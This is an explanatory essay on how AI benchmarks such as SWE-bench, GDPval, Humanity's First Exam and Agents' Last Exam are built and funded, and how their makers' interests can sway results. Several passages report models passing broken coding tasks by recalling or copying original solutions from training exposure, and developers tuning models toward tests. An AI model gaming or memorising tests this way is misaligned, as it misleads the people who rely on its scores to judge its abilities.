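GPT-6 Astra was the best of 25 models with 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have done well by guessing from the questions alone. Software that let models zoom in and inspect images repeatedly helped, but the best combination reached only 59.3% on a subset of 388 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken the lead on the full test with 55.4%.

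This method avoids the main weakness of Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers selected tasks on which people agreed instead of tasks that models failed, so a wrong official answer did not make a task more likely to be selected. People outside the review process scored 93.1%, which means they usually reached the official answers too. But only 20 people took the test, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow group may share assumptions, such as what a facial expression means.

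The paper's error analysis would help a developer decide what data to buy. In tasks about whether an object fits or an action is possible, 62% of models' failures came from misjudging size. A developer could try to fix this by training on thousands of similar tasks, and Scale already has annotators, instructions and a review process for producing them. A data company therefore has a reason to pay for this research, although Guo and colleagues do not advertise such data.

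### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety also worked together on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much freelance work AI agents can do. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety was the first author of the 2025 paper that introduced it. The index uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

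The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. These scores correspond to 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects. With that many projects, a gap must be about 7 points to be statistically significant, so the index cannot reliably rank the three. The scores show rapid progress since 2025, but most of the projects were still beyond every agent.

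The index is cheaper to create than a test like APEX-Agents because it reuses tasks and model solutions from work that clients had already paid for. But people have to judge every result, which makes each new evaluation expensive and gives an organisation with trained evaluators an advantage over a university group.

### Scale's rankings after Meta's investment

Scale AI says that it has many partners in AI and that "we take neutrality seriously". In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive and a senior author on Humanity's Last Exam, left to lead Meta's AI work. Within days, news outlets reported that Google planned to stop buying from Scale and that OpenAI was winding down its purchases.

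The deal weakened the commercial case for trusting Scale. Before it, Scale sold data to several rival developers and could have lost the others' business by favouring one in a ranking. Afterwards, one developer owned nearly half of Scale, and some of that developer's rivals had less business with Scale to withdraw. This doesn't prove that Scale changed any score, but it gives outsiders more reason to ask for evidence.

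The *Nature* paper does not mention this conflict. The organisers submitted it a month before the deal, and *Nature* accepted it five months after the deal. The published version gives Wang's affiliation as Scale AI and declares no competing interests, even though Scale sold training data to developers whose models the exam tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the other organisation, also advises Scale and xAI.

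Scale's rankings do not show obvious favouritism. Of the 17 that named a leader in October 2026, Anthropic and Meta each led five, OpenAI four and Google three. Some of these rankings overlap, so the totals are only a rough guide. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Meta's best model scored 37.4% and came seventh of the 25 models in the paper. Meta took none of the top three places on the Remote Labor Index.

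On other tests, Meta's Muse models took the top three places in each of finance, law and crisis support. One of the three in crisis support is muse-glimmer-30b, whose name suggests a fairly small model. Meta may simply have built models that are good at these tasks. It may also have trained them on material from Scale that resembles the tests, which could raise their scores even if the marking was honest. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same models on similar tests from an organisation that does not sell data to Meta.

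Scale uses private questions on some of its tests and says it will list a model only the first time its developer encounters the questions. But the finance ranking includes three of Meta's Muse models, and Scale labels only two of them as new. Scale probably tested Meta's models more than once, which suggests that the rule does not cover every test. Outsiders also have to trust Scale to enforce the rule.

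### Whether customers keep the tests honest

A data company can reply that its customers need honest measurement. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training has to know whether its new data worked. If a supplier's tests overstated every model's abilities, the developer would waste money on methods that did not help, and it would eventually find out from its users. A data company that cheated would also risk its reputation with its other customers.

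This argument is sound for tests that a developer uses internally, but weaker for public rankings, which developers also use as advertising. A developer may want an accurate private report on its model's faults and a flattering public score. A supplier could provide both, because the readers of the public ranking don't pay the supplier.

Some evidence suggests that Scale has been willing to publish unflattering results. Its 2024 arithmetic test, GSM1k, showed that several companies' models did worse on new problems than on old ones. Scale and the Center for AI Safety also published their own 15.4% estimate of disagreement on the exam. But neither case is a good test of whether Scale would publish a result that hurt Meta in particular, because GSM1k came out before Meta's investment and the exam's errors lowered all the leading models' scores in much the same way.

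Bias in what a data company chooses to measure is harder to detect than bias in the marking. Scale earns money when developers need human-written data, so it has a reason to look for and publicise weaknesses that such data might fix. A test can be accurate and still mislead readers about which weaknesses matter most. Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, may be an example, although that skill is useful enough that a university group might have tested it too.

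Outsiders can check some of Scale's tests, which is more reliable than judging the company's motives. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit the questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they are public. Artificial Analysis can also run models on HLE-Diamond, the refined version, without relying on Scale's scores. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues had models from three companies mark the same answers. The models agreed on more than 95% of them, and Claude Opus 5, the main judge, did not favour its own answers.

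The organisers kept some of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam private so that they could tell whether developers had trained on the public ones. Scale says on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* that it does not report scores on the private set. Testing the leading models on it would be fairly cheap, since each question needs only a short answer.

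## Benchmarks made by the developers they measure

SWE-bench, a test of software repair, went from a university to an AI developer to a data company in less than two years. A Princeton-led team released it in October 2023, OpenAI published a corrected version in August 2024, and Scale AI released a harder successor in September 2025. In 2026 OpenAI audited both later versions and withdrew its support for both. Developers need accurate tests for their own decisions and can spend heavily on checking them, but they also use the scores as advertising.

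### How OpenAI came to check SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench from 2,294 bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and the rest passed before it and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved about 2% of the tasks.

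The Princeton team did not have to write any tasks, because the programmers had left behind the reports, fixes and tests. But the programmers had written each test to check one particular fix. In one task, a user complains that the software library scikit-learn ignores a certain setting. The hidden test requires the exact warning message that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model isn't shown, so a good repair without that message would fail.

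OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. Such a strict rule could also remove sound tasks. If each reviewer wrongly found a serious fault in 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, OpenAI would have discarded 27% of them.

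With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Those figures imply that it could solve only about 8% of the discarded tasks, so most of them were probably faulty or unusually hard, but some were workable.

The screening took about 5,100 separate reviews. If each took half an hour and reviewers were paid the same hourly rate as GPQA's experts, the total cost would be about $255,000, twice GPQA's whole budget. OpenAI had reason to make that effort because it was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. The Princeton researchers cooperated, and two of them co-wrote OpenAI's announcement.

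### Faults in 82 of the 500 tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

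- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks that o3 struggled with, a group especially likely to include faulty ones. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record.

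GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included memorized information about roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6 points, enough to hide many real failures on other tasks.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given hints, so another model checked the cases of strong contamination for leaks. The results are convincing evidence that all three models had seen parts of the benchmark. OpenAI's broader claim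 that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test is plausible, but the company did not say how many tasks each model remembered or how much that raised its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available.

### Scale AI's successor

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 longer tasks, according to the software company Tessl. Scale published 731 of them, held back 858, and took the other 276 from start-ups' private code, which AI developers are unlikely to have in their training data. The tasks still came from the histories of real projects, so their tests could have the same faults as SWE-bench's.

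OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks in a coding benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classified 249 as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

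The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed roughly 30 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed the missing requirements or reproduced the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

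OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it. It now wants experienced software developers to write new tasks for testing models. That would give up the main saving that let a university team build SWE-bench, which came from reusing work programmers had already done. Scale's experience shows that even a company with plenty of expert labour can publish a faulty test if it takes its answers from work done for another purpose.

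### What developers can do that outsiders can't

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests before, during and after a model's training. Outsiders can't test a model before its release unless the developer lets them, so a nonprofit or university usually starts months after the developer does. Developers can also read a model's full reasoning, which they often hide from outsiders. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's reasoning and noticed the model remembering a detail from a software project's release notes.

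Developers can also afford to repeat a test far more often than outsiders can. OpenAI ran o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times to find the tasks the model could not solve reliably. At the prices Shi and colleagues recorded in mid-2026, 64 passes would cost an outsider between $46,000 and $60,000. These advantages matter more for checking and running a test than for writing one. But developers also have reasons to write tests, since they have to decide what to improve next and whether a new model is safe to release.

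OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to test whether models can do work that people are paid for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks call for products such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. OpenAI released 220 of them. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 38.8%.

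GDPval is an expensive way to test a model. A task took an expert about seven hours, so at GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, paying experts to complete all 1,320 tasks once would cost over $900,000, not including the judging. The judgements are also less certain than an answer key, since two professionals agreed on which product was better only about 71% of the time. But GDPval avoids the main fault of the SWE-bench tests, because a judge can accept a good solution that the task's author had not thought of.

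In OpenAI's PaperBench, also from 2025, an agent has to write all the code needed to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues worked with the papers' own authors to break each replication down into smaller and smaller requirements, ending with 8,316 criteria that a marker can judge separately. Each part has a weight, and the score for a larger part is the weighted average of the smaller ones. Suppose preparing the data has a weight of 1 and running the experiment has a weight of 3. An agent that scores 100% on the first and 20% on the second gets:

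(1 × 100 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 40%

An agent can earn partial credit on a project it fails to finish, so the test is useful to a developer well before any model can reproduce a whole paper. The partial scores also show which stage of the work goes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored about 41% after 48 hours of work.

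### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of reliability on 544 simple prompts, needed much less expertise. For one prompt, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. A model attempts each prompt four times, and the main score is the share of groups of four similar prompts in which it gets all 16 answers right.

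Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 groups of five prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a small panel failed it at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried the first prompt in each group, and the team dropped the 64 groups in which fewer than three people got it right. After a further audit, the team removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers or problems with marking. Finally, the team cut each remaining group to four prompts.

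The audit removed 46% of the groups that had passed the human test. Selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty questions, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. But the number of steaming mugs is much easier to check than the anatomy of a hummingbird. The 1,260 human answers took a median of 1.5 minutes per question, or very roughly 32 hours in total, which a university group could have managed.

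OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took the first two places with 92.4% and 86.9%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 85.8%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 80.5%, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. The margins of error for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision prompts. A developer can use this result directly, since it suggests that the model's vision needs work and that longer reasoning will not fix it.

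Several choices in the design could favour one company or another:

- **The marker.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked every answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rechecked the failures and thought that only 3% of the wrong answers might be acceptable. But that check did not cover answers marked correct, so it would not reveal a marker that was too generous to Gemini models.
- **Refusals.** Google counted a refusal to answer as a failure, and only Anthropic's models refused. Without this rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues published both figures, and the ranking barely changes.
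- **The panel.** The final panel had three Google models, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. The prompts therefore probably target the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more than those of OpenAI's. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this would help explain why OpenAI came first.

The first choice could help Google, the second hurts Anthropic, and the third probably helps OpenAI. Readers would see few of these effects if Google had published only the scores.

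Google released 112 of the prompts, about 20%, and kept the other 432 private. Models rank in almost the same order on the public prompts as on the full set, so outsiders can roughly check the rankings. But only Google can test experimental models on the private prompts whenever it likes. OpenAI had a similar advantage with most of FrontierMath.

### Choosing a flattering test

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which tests to report, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but their scores on any one test differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one developer runs 20 tests and reports only its best five, its model will appear to lead by an average of about 2.4 points. A developer that designs its own tests has even more freedom, since it can choose a subject in which it already knows its model is strong.

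Baack and colleagues found that developers had a lot of freedom to select benchmarks this way in 2025. Of the benchmarks in their sample, 63.2% were used by only one model builder, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Different builders also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities. The researchers conclude that benchmarks in announcements work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements.

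Self-made tests can account for at most 36 of the 146 benchmarks with a single user, because developers reported scores on only 36 benchmarks that they had helped to create. Some of the other reasons are innocent, since a company releasing a video model needs different tests from one releasing a model that writes code. The figures show that readers often can't compare models from different companies, which makes selective reporting hard to detect, but they don't measure how often it happens.

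*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks are a source of power because high scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and that these rewards increasingly go to wealthy laboratories as competitive systems become more expensive to build. Researchers then work towards the targets those laboratories favour, and smaller groups have less influence over what counts as progress. The paper draws on Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice, in which ordinary practices can cause harm even if each person's conduct is defensible. On this view, OpenAI could run GDPval with complete honesty and still have too much say over which kinds of work the field tries to automate.

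The history of SWE-bench supports that part of their argument, which does not depend on anyone cheating. OpenAI's advice helped make one benchmark a standard, helped replace it with another, and then turned developers away from the replacement. The company's audits were useful, but few university groups could have had the same influence with the same findings.

Branford and Kraft's examples of manipulation did not require the developer to own the test. They cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also mention developers who tailor systems to SWE-bench. The FrontierMath arrangement gave OpenAI unusual access, but the claim that it "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes too far, because Anthropic's models later did well on the same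 problems without that access.

Developers can also choose when to abandon a test. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 80.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 80.0%. OpenAI criticized SWE-bench Pro a day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The evidence for dropping both tests was good, although the timing invites suspicion. Claude's lead on SWE-bench Verified was only four or five tasks out of 500, and Artificial Analysis had already abandoned SWE-bench Pro for its own reasons.

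### When the maker's own model loses

Developers can answer that they have published tests on which their rivals did better. The table shows the results at release for three such tests and for HealthBench, a medical conversation test that OpenAI made with 262 doctors.

| Test | Maker | Leading model | Maker's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, 2025 | OpenAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21.0% | o1, 13.2% |
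| HealthBench, 2025 | OpenAI | o3, 60% | o3, 60% |
| GDPval, 2025 | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | GPT-5, 38.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, 2026 | Google DeepMind | GPT-6.2 Astra, 92.4% | Gemini 4 Neon, 85.8% |

GDPval is the clearest case of a developer publishing a result that is awkward for itself. OpenAI paid for an expensive test of a commercially important ability and announced that a competitor was well ahead. Google's result is also awkward, especially because its flagship model did worse than a cheaper Google model.

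PaperBench is a less clear case because the ranking depended on the scaffold, the software around the model. The scores in the table come from a simple scaffold that let agents stop early, and with it Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's o1. With a second scaffold that made agents work until their time ran out, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. OpenAI reported both results, but if it had published only the favourable one, readers would have had no obvious reason to object.

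These cases are good evidence that OpenAI and Google do not simply suppress tests that they lose, but outsiders can't tell how many unflattering tests the companies never published. Losing at first may also do a developer little harm if it expects to catch up. In December 2025, less than three months after GDPval came out, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The new model may have been much better at office work, which was the point of having the target. But a company that sets a target and trains towards it will tend to improve faster there than on work it doesn't measure.

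Outside checks on a benchmark are more useful than its developer's willingness to lose to competitors on it. Engineers at any company can inspect the public SWE-bench tasks and decide whether OpenAI judged them fairly. Private tests can't be checked this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, such a system could let an outsider run secret questions on a closed model without revealing them to its developer. That would make it harder for developers to train on a test, but they would still choose which scores to announce.

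## Hard benchmarks still led by universities

In June 2026, a group led by the University of California, Berkeley released Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work. The best agent passed about a quarter of its public tasks. A university laboratory also led OSWorld 2.0, another hard agent benchmark from the same month, and Stanford researchers helped create Terminal-Bench. Universities can evidently still design hard tests, but all three of these benchmarks had help from Snorkel AI, a company that sells expert data. Some of the developers whose models Terminal-Bench measures also sponsor it.

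### Finished projects as exam tasks

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to build Agents' Last Exam. Six of the seven core contributors are at Berkeley, and the wider team includes Dawn Song, who co-wrote MMLU and MATH. The team decided what to cover by screening 1,016 entries in a US government database of occupations for work that people do mainly on a computer. They grouped the results into 51 fields and added four newer ones.

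A task goes through five stages:

1. An advisory committee helps to find experts in each field.
2. An expert uploads a past project that took days or weeks, with its input files, the software used, the finished product and a way to check it.
3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as a conference does with papers.
4. Engineers turn the project into a task that an agent can attempt on a virtual computer, and test it themselves.
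5. A committee of experts checks that the reference answer is right and that the marking is neither too strict nor too lax.

At release, the pool held 1,490 task instances. Outside submissions supplied 960 of them, and the other 530 were commissioned. An instance is one runnable case, so 18 machine parts that need the same kind of cutting instructions count as 18 instances. The team published 150 instances, kept 1,017 private and still had to check the other 323.

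In one task, an agent must simulate hot plastic filling a mould and report figures such as the pressure and cycle time. A program checks most of the figures against a hidden reference, allowing an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but estimated some of the results instead of reading them from the software, and scored 0.476 out of 1.

Many tasks also have an all-or-nothing condition:

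score = gate × quality

The gate is 1 if the work meets the basic requirements and 0 if it doesn't. In a music task, the agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a digital music file and a screenshot. It exported only the music file, so it scored zero however accurate the notes were.

### How hard the exam is now

The hardest tier has 38 tasks. At release, four of the mainstream combinations of model and scaffold each solved one task and the others solved none, for an average below 1%. That figure overstates the difficulty of the exam as a whole, because the team put the hardest tasks in this tier and a task counts as solved only if it earns full marks. With partial credit, the best average score in the tier was about 13%.

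Overall scores on the public tasks have risen quickly. The table uses leaderboards from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the archived *Agents' Last Exam* and the current *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

| Leaderboard | Leading model | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 43.0% |
| Version 1.0, archived | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% |
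| Version 1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The last two rows cover different sets of tasks, 147 in version 1.0 and 122 in version 1.1, so part of the latest rise may come from the change of tasks. With 122 tasks, a gap between two models scoring near 45% is statistically significant only if it is at least about 12 points, treating their results as independent. The top ten models are all within 11 points of the leader, so the exam cannot reliably rank them, although scores still have plenty of room to rise. The current leaderboard does not list separate results for the hardest tier.

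Developers have adopted the exam. OpenAI listed it first among the computer-use results in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 59.3%. That matches the model's partial-credit score on the archived leaderboard, where it passed only 34.2% of the tasks. OpenAI labelled its OSWorld 2.0 result as a partial score but did not label this one, so readers could easily think the model had completed nearly 60% of the exam.

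The private pool offers some protection against contamination. The team plans to publish a new set of tasks about every six months, retire old ones and use private tasks for official rankings. Version 1.1 came out within six months of the exam's release, but its leaderboard still covers only public tasks. It is too early to tell whether the updates will continue for longer than those to LiveCodeBench, the university-made programming test, which seem to have stopped after about two years.

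### Why experts hand over their work

Experts who contribute a task that enters the benchmark can become co-authors of the paper, and the best contributions earn a share of more than $100,000 in awards. That $100,000 is about $104 for each of the 960 outside submissions, while the data company Mercor spent more than $2,500 a task on its first APEX benchmark. The exam saves money mainly because someone else, often an employer or a research funder, has usually already paid for the project. MMLU saved money in the same way by using existing exam questions.

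Contributors also seem to value being part of the work. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Snorkel AI's transcript of a talk by Sun and Han, a speaker recalls renaming "reject" as "major revision" to avoid discouraging people. Engineers do the programming, so a geologist or accountant can contribute without writing code.

This is good evidence that a university group can recruit hundreds of professionals, as data companies do. Mercor recruited 256 for APEX-Agents, and the Berkeley group found about as many. But a group that relies mostly on volunteers has less control over who they are. Universities make up roughly two thirds of the 118 affiliations in the paper, although contributors also come from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and AstraZeneca. Version 1.1 has 19 public tasks each in computing and mathematics, in business and finance, and in health and medicine, but only two in law. Lawyers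 probably value co-authorship less than scientists do, and lawyers' past projects usually contain clients' secrets. A company can avoid both problems by paying lawyers to invent realistic cases.

Running the benchmark is also expensive. Sun and colleagues report that one attempt at one task costs $3 to $10 with a frontier agent. At that rate, a single run of all 1,167 checked tasks would cost $3,500 to $11,700 per model. The group repeated runs for only some combinations because its computing budget was limited. In the talk, the speaker said that testing one Claude configuration on 100 tasks had cost $4,000. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard was also expensive to run.

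### OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts while new emails arrive. XLANG Lab, which led the project, is at the University of Hong Kong, according to Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort*. The benchmark has 108 tasks and 31 imitation websites, including a bank and an email service. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task.

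The laboratory needed few outside experts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each subject from video tutorials, manuals and the software itself, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were "expensive to scale". Questionnaires were cheap but produced few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details.

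Two other annotators then completed each task to check it. If the average time was close to the median, the checks took about 350 hours, which would cost $35,000 at the $100 an hour GPQA paid its specialists. Building the websites and writing the marking programs must have taken much longer, but a university laboratory has people who can do this work. The method's weakness is that someone who has learned accounting software from videos may not know which mistakes matter to an accountant.

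The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks, although it had reached 83.5% on a checked version of the first OSWorld. The agents could operate the software but tended to forget instructions, miss new messages and guess when they should have asked. Claude Opus 5 has since raised the top score on Snorkel AI's page to 44.3%.

Terminal-Bench is harder to classify as a university benchmark. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit, and Harbor, an open-source project for running agent tests, host its third version, Terminal-Bench 3.0. Snorkel AI names four leaders, one of whom, Ludwig Schmidt, is at Stanford. Version 3.0 was called Frontier-Bench for a time but went back to its original name after a vote by the benchmark's online community, according to Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*.

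Volunteers and companies write the tasks for Terminal-Bench. The first version had 100 contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub (Terminal-Bench, 2025). For version 3.0, contributors posted an idea for approval, wrote the task and revised it with reviewers. The call for contributions promised credit for even one accepted task and listed contributors by how many of their tasks were accepted. This rewards companies that can assign many employees to the work. A Scale AI executive quoted by Scale Labs calls the company one of the largest contributors.

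*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Marten, Shaw and Konwinski) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Scale AI and Snorkel AI among its sponsors. According to *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (Marten), OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute gave grants for the leaderboard runs. So developers help pay for measurements of their own models, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The arrangement is safer for Terminal-Bench because several rivals pay and the organisers build the tasks in public, so no sponsor has exclusive access. But public tasks are easier to train on, and the sponsors may share an interest in favouring some kinds of test.

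### What Snorkel AI gives and gets

Snorkel AI began as a research project at Stanford and became a company in 2019. In February 2026 it announced $3 million in Open Benchmarks Grants. Its *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that academic and open-source teams often lack the resources to build good benchmarks. Partners such as Hugging Face and Together AI provide advice and credits for their services.

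In July, Snorkel AI (2026) named the first six supported projects: Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, Frontier-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Continual Learning Bench and SlopCode Bench. Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Hong Kong or Wisconsin–Madison worked on at least five of them. The company had received hundreds of applications, which suggests many groups want help with benchmarks, though free help would also attract applicants who could manage without it.

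Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* rule out any cash, although its announcements mention "funding". Recipients get expert data, engineers' time and credits, and the stated value of a grant is Snorkel's estimate of what these services are worth. The company may therefore spend much less than the $3 million. A university can't use such a grant to pay a student's salary or hire its own experts, but it gets access to experts Snorkel has already found.

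Recipients own what they make, but they have to release it under an open licence, acknowledge Snorkel and let the company use their names in its publicity. These terms are fairly generous compared with FrontierMath, where OpenAI owns the original problems. Since outsiders can inspect and reuse the published material, Snorkel has less control over the results than it would over a private test.

Snorkel AI also expects commercial benefits. In its job advertisement for a *Research Partnerships Manager*, it asks the successful candidate to turn research into "market presence" and measures success partly by citations, enquiries and "pipeline influence", meaning the programme's effect on possible sales. A popular benchmark can also create demand for Snorkel's main product. The speaker in the Berkeley talk described how developers follow a good benchmark, collect training data to do better on it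 and then announce record scores.

One of Snorkel's own experiments gives developers who want a higher benchmark score a reason to buy that data. Snorkel AI reports that after it trained an open-weight model on 1,105 professional tasks written in the style of OpenAI's GDPval, the model's pass rate on GDPval's public tasks rose from 31.9% to 40.7%. The gain could reflect a real improvement in office work, as the company argues, or partly better preparation for that kind of test.

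A committee of six reviews the applications. Snorkel AI's *Funding the next wave of frontier benchmarks* says that the company does not direct the committee's decisions. Five members work at universities, but one of them, Chris Ré of Stanford, co-founded Snorkel. Another member, Schmidt, leads one of the funded projects. Members may step aside in such cases, and good researchers in a small field often know one another, but outsiders have to take the committee's independence partly on trust.

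Snorkel is also closely involved in Agents' Last Exam. Two of the exam's 32 organisers work at the company, including Vincent Sunn Chen, who runs the grants programme. The paper also acknowledges the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, a philanthropic organisation, and UniPat AI for financial support and credits. The project probably didn't depend on Snorkel's help. The company began reviewing applications in March, and the paper appeared in early June with 1,490 tasks. Unless Snorkel was helping before the programme opened, the Berkeley group must have designed the exam and collected many of the tasks without a Snorkel grant.

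### Foundations and venture investors

Foundations have supported university benchmarks for years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded a fellowship behind MMLU and later issued a request for proposals for new benchmarks. A foundation usually has no training data to sell, so it mainly influences which subjects get tested. A foundation worried about dangerous AI, for instance, has more reason to support a test of hacking than a test of bookkeeping.

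The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also gives grants. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) announced awards to three of SWE-bench's creators and to Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles. They did not disclose the amounts. The firm takes no share in the projects and says it wants to support work outside the major laboratories. It also invests in AI companies, which benefit from free tests and software, and a grant connects it early with researchers who might start such a company.

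SWE-bench is a better example of help for university work than ARC-AGI, which did not begin at a university. SWE-bench's creators were at Princeton, but the grant came in 2025, almost two years after they released the benchmark. It could support maintenance and later projects, but it is weak evidence of who can afford to create a hard test.

### Berkeley's chatbot leaderboard becomes a company

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates a rating for each model from millions of votes. In the usual form of this calculation, the chance that model A beats model B is:

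P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10<sup>(B's rating − A's rating)/400</sup>]

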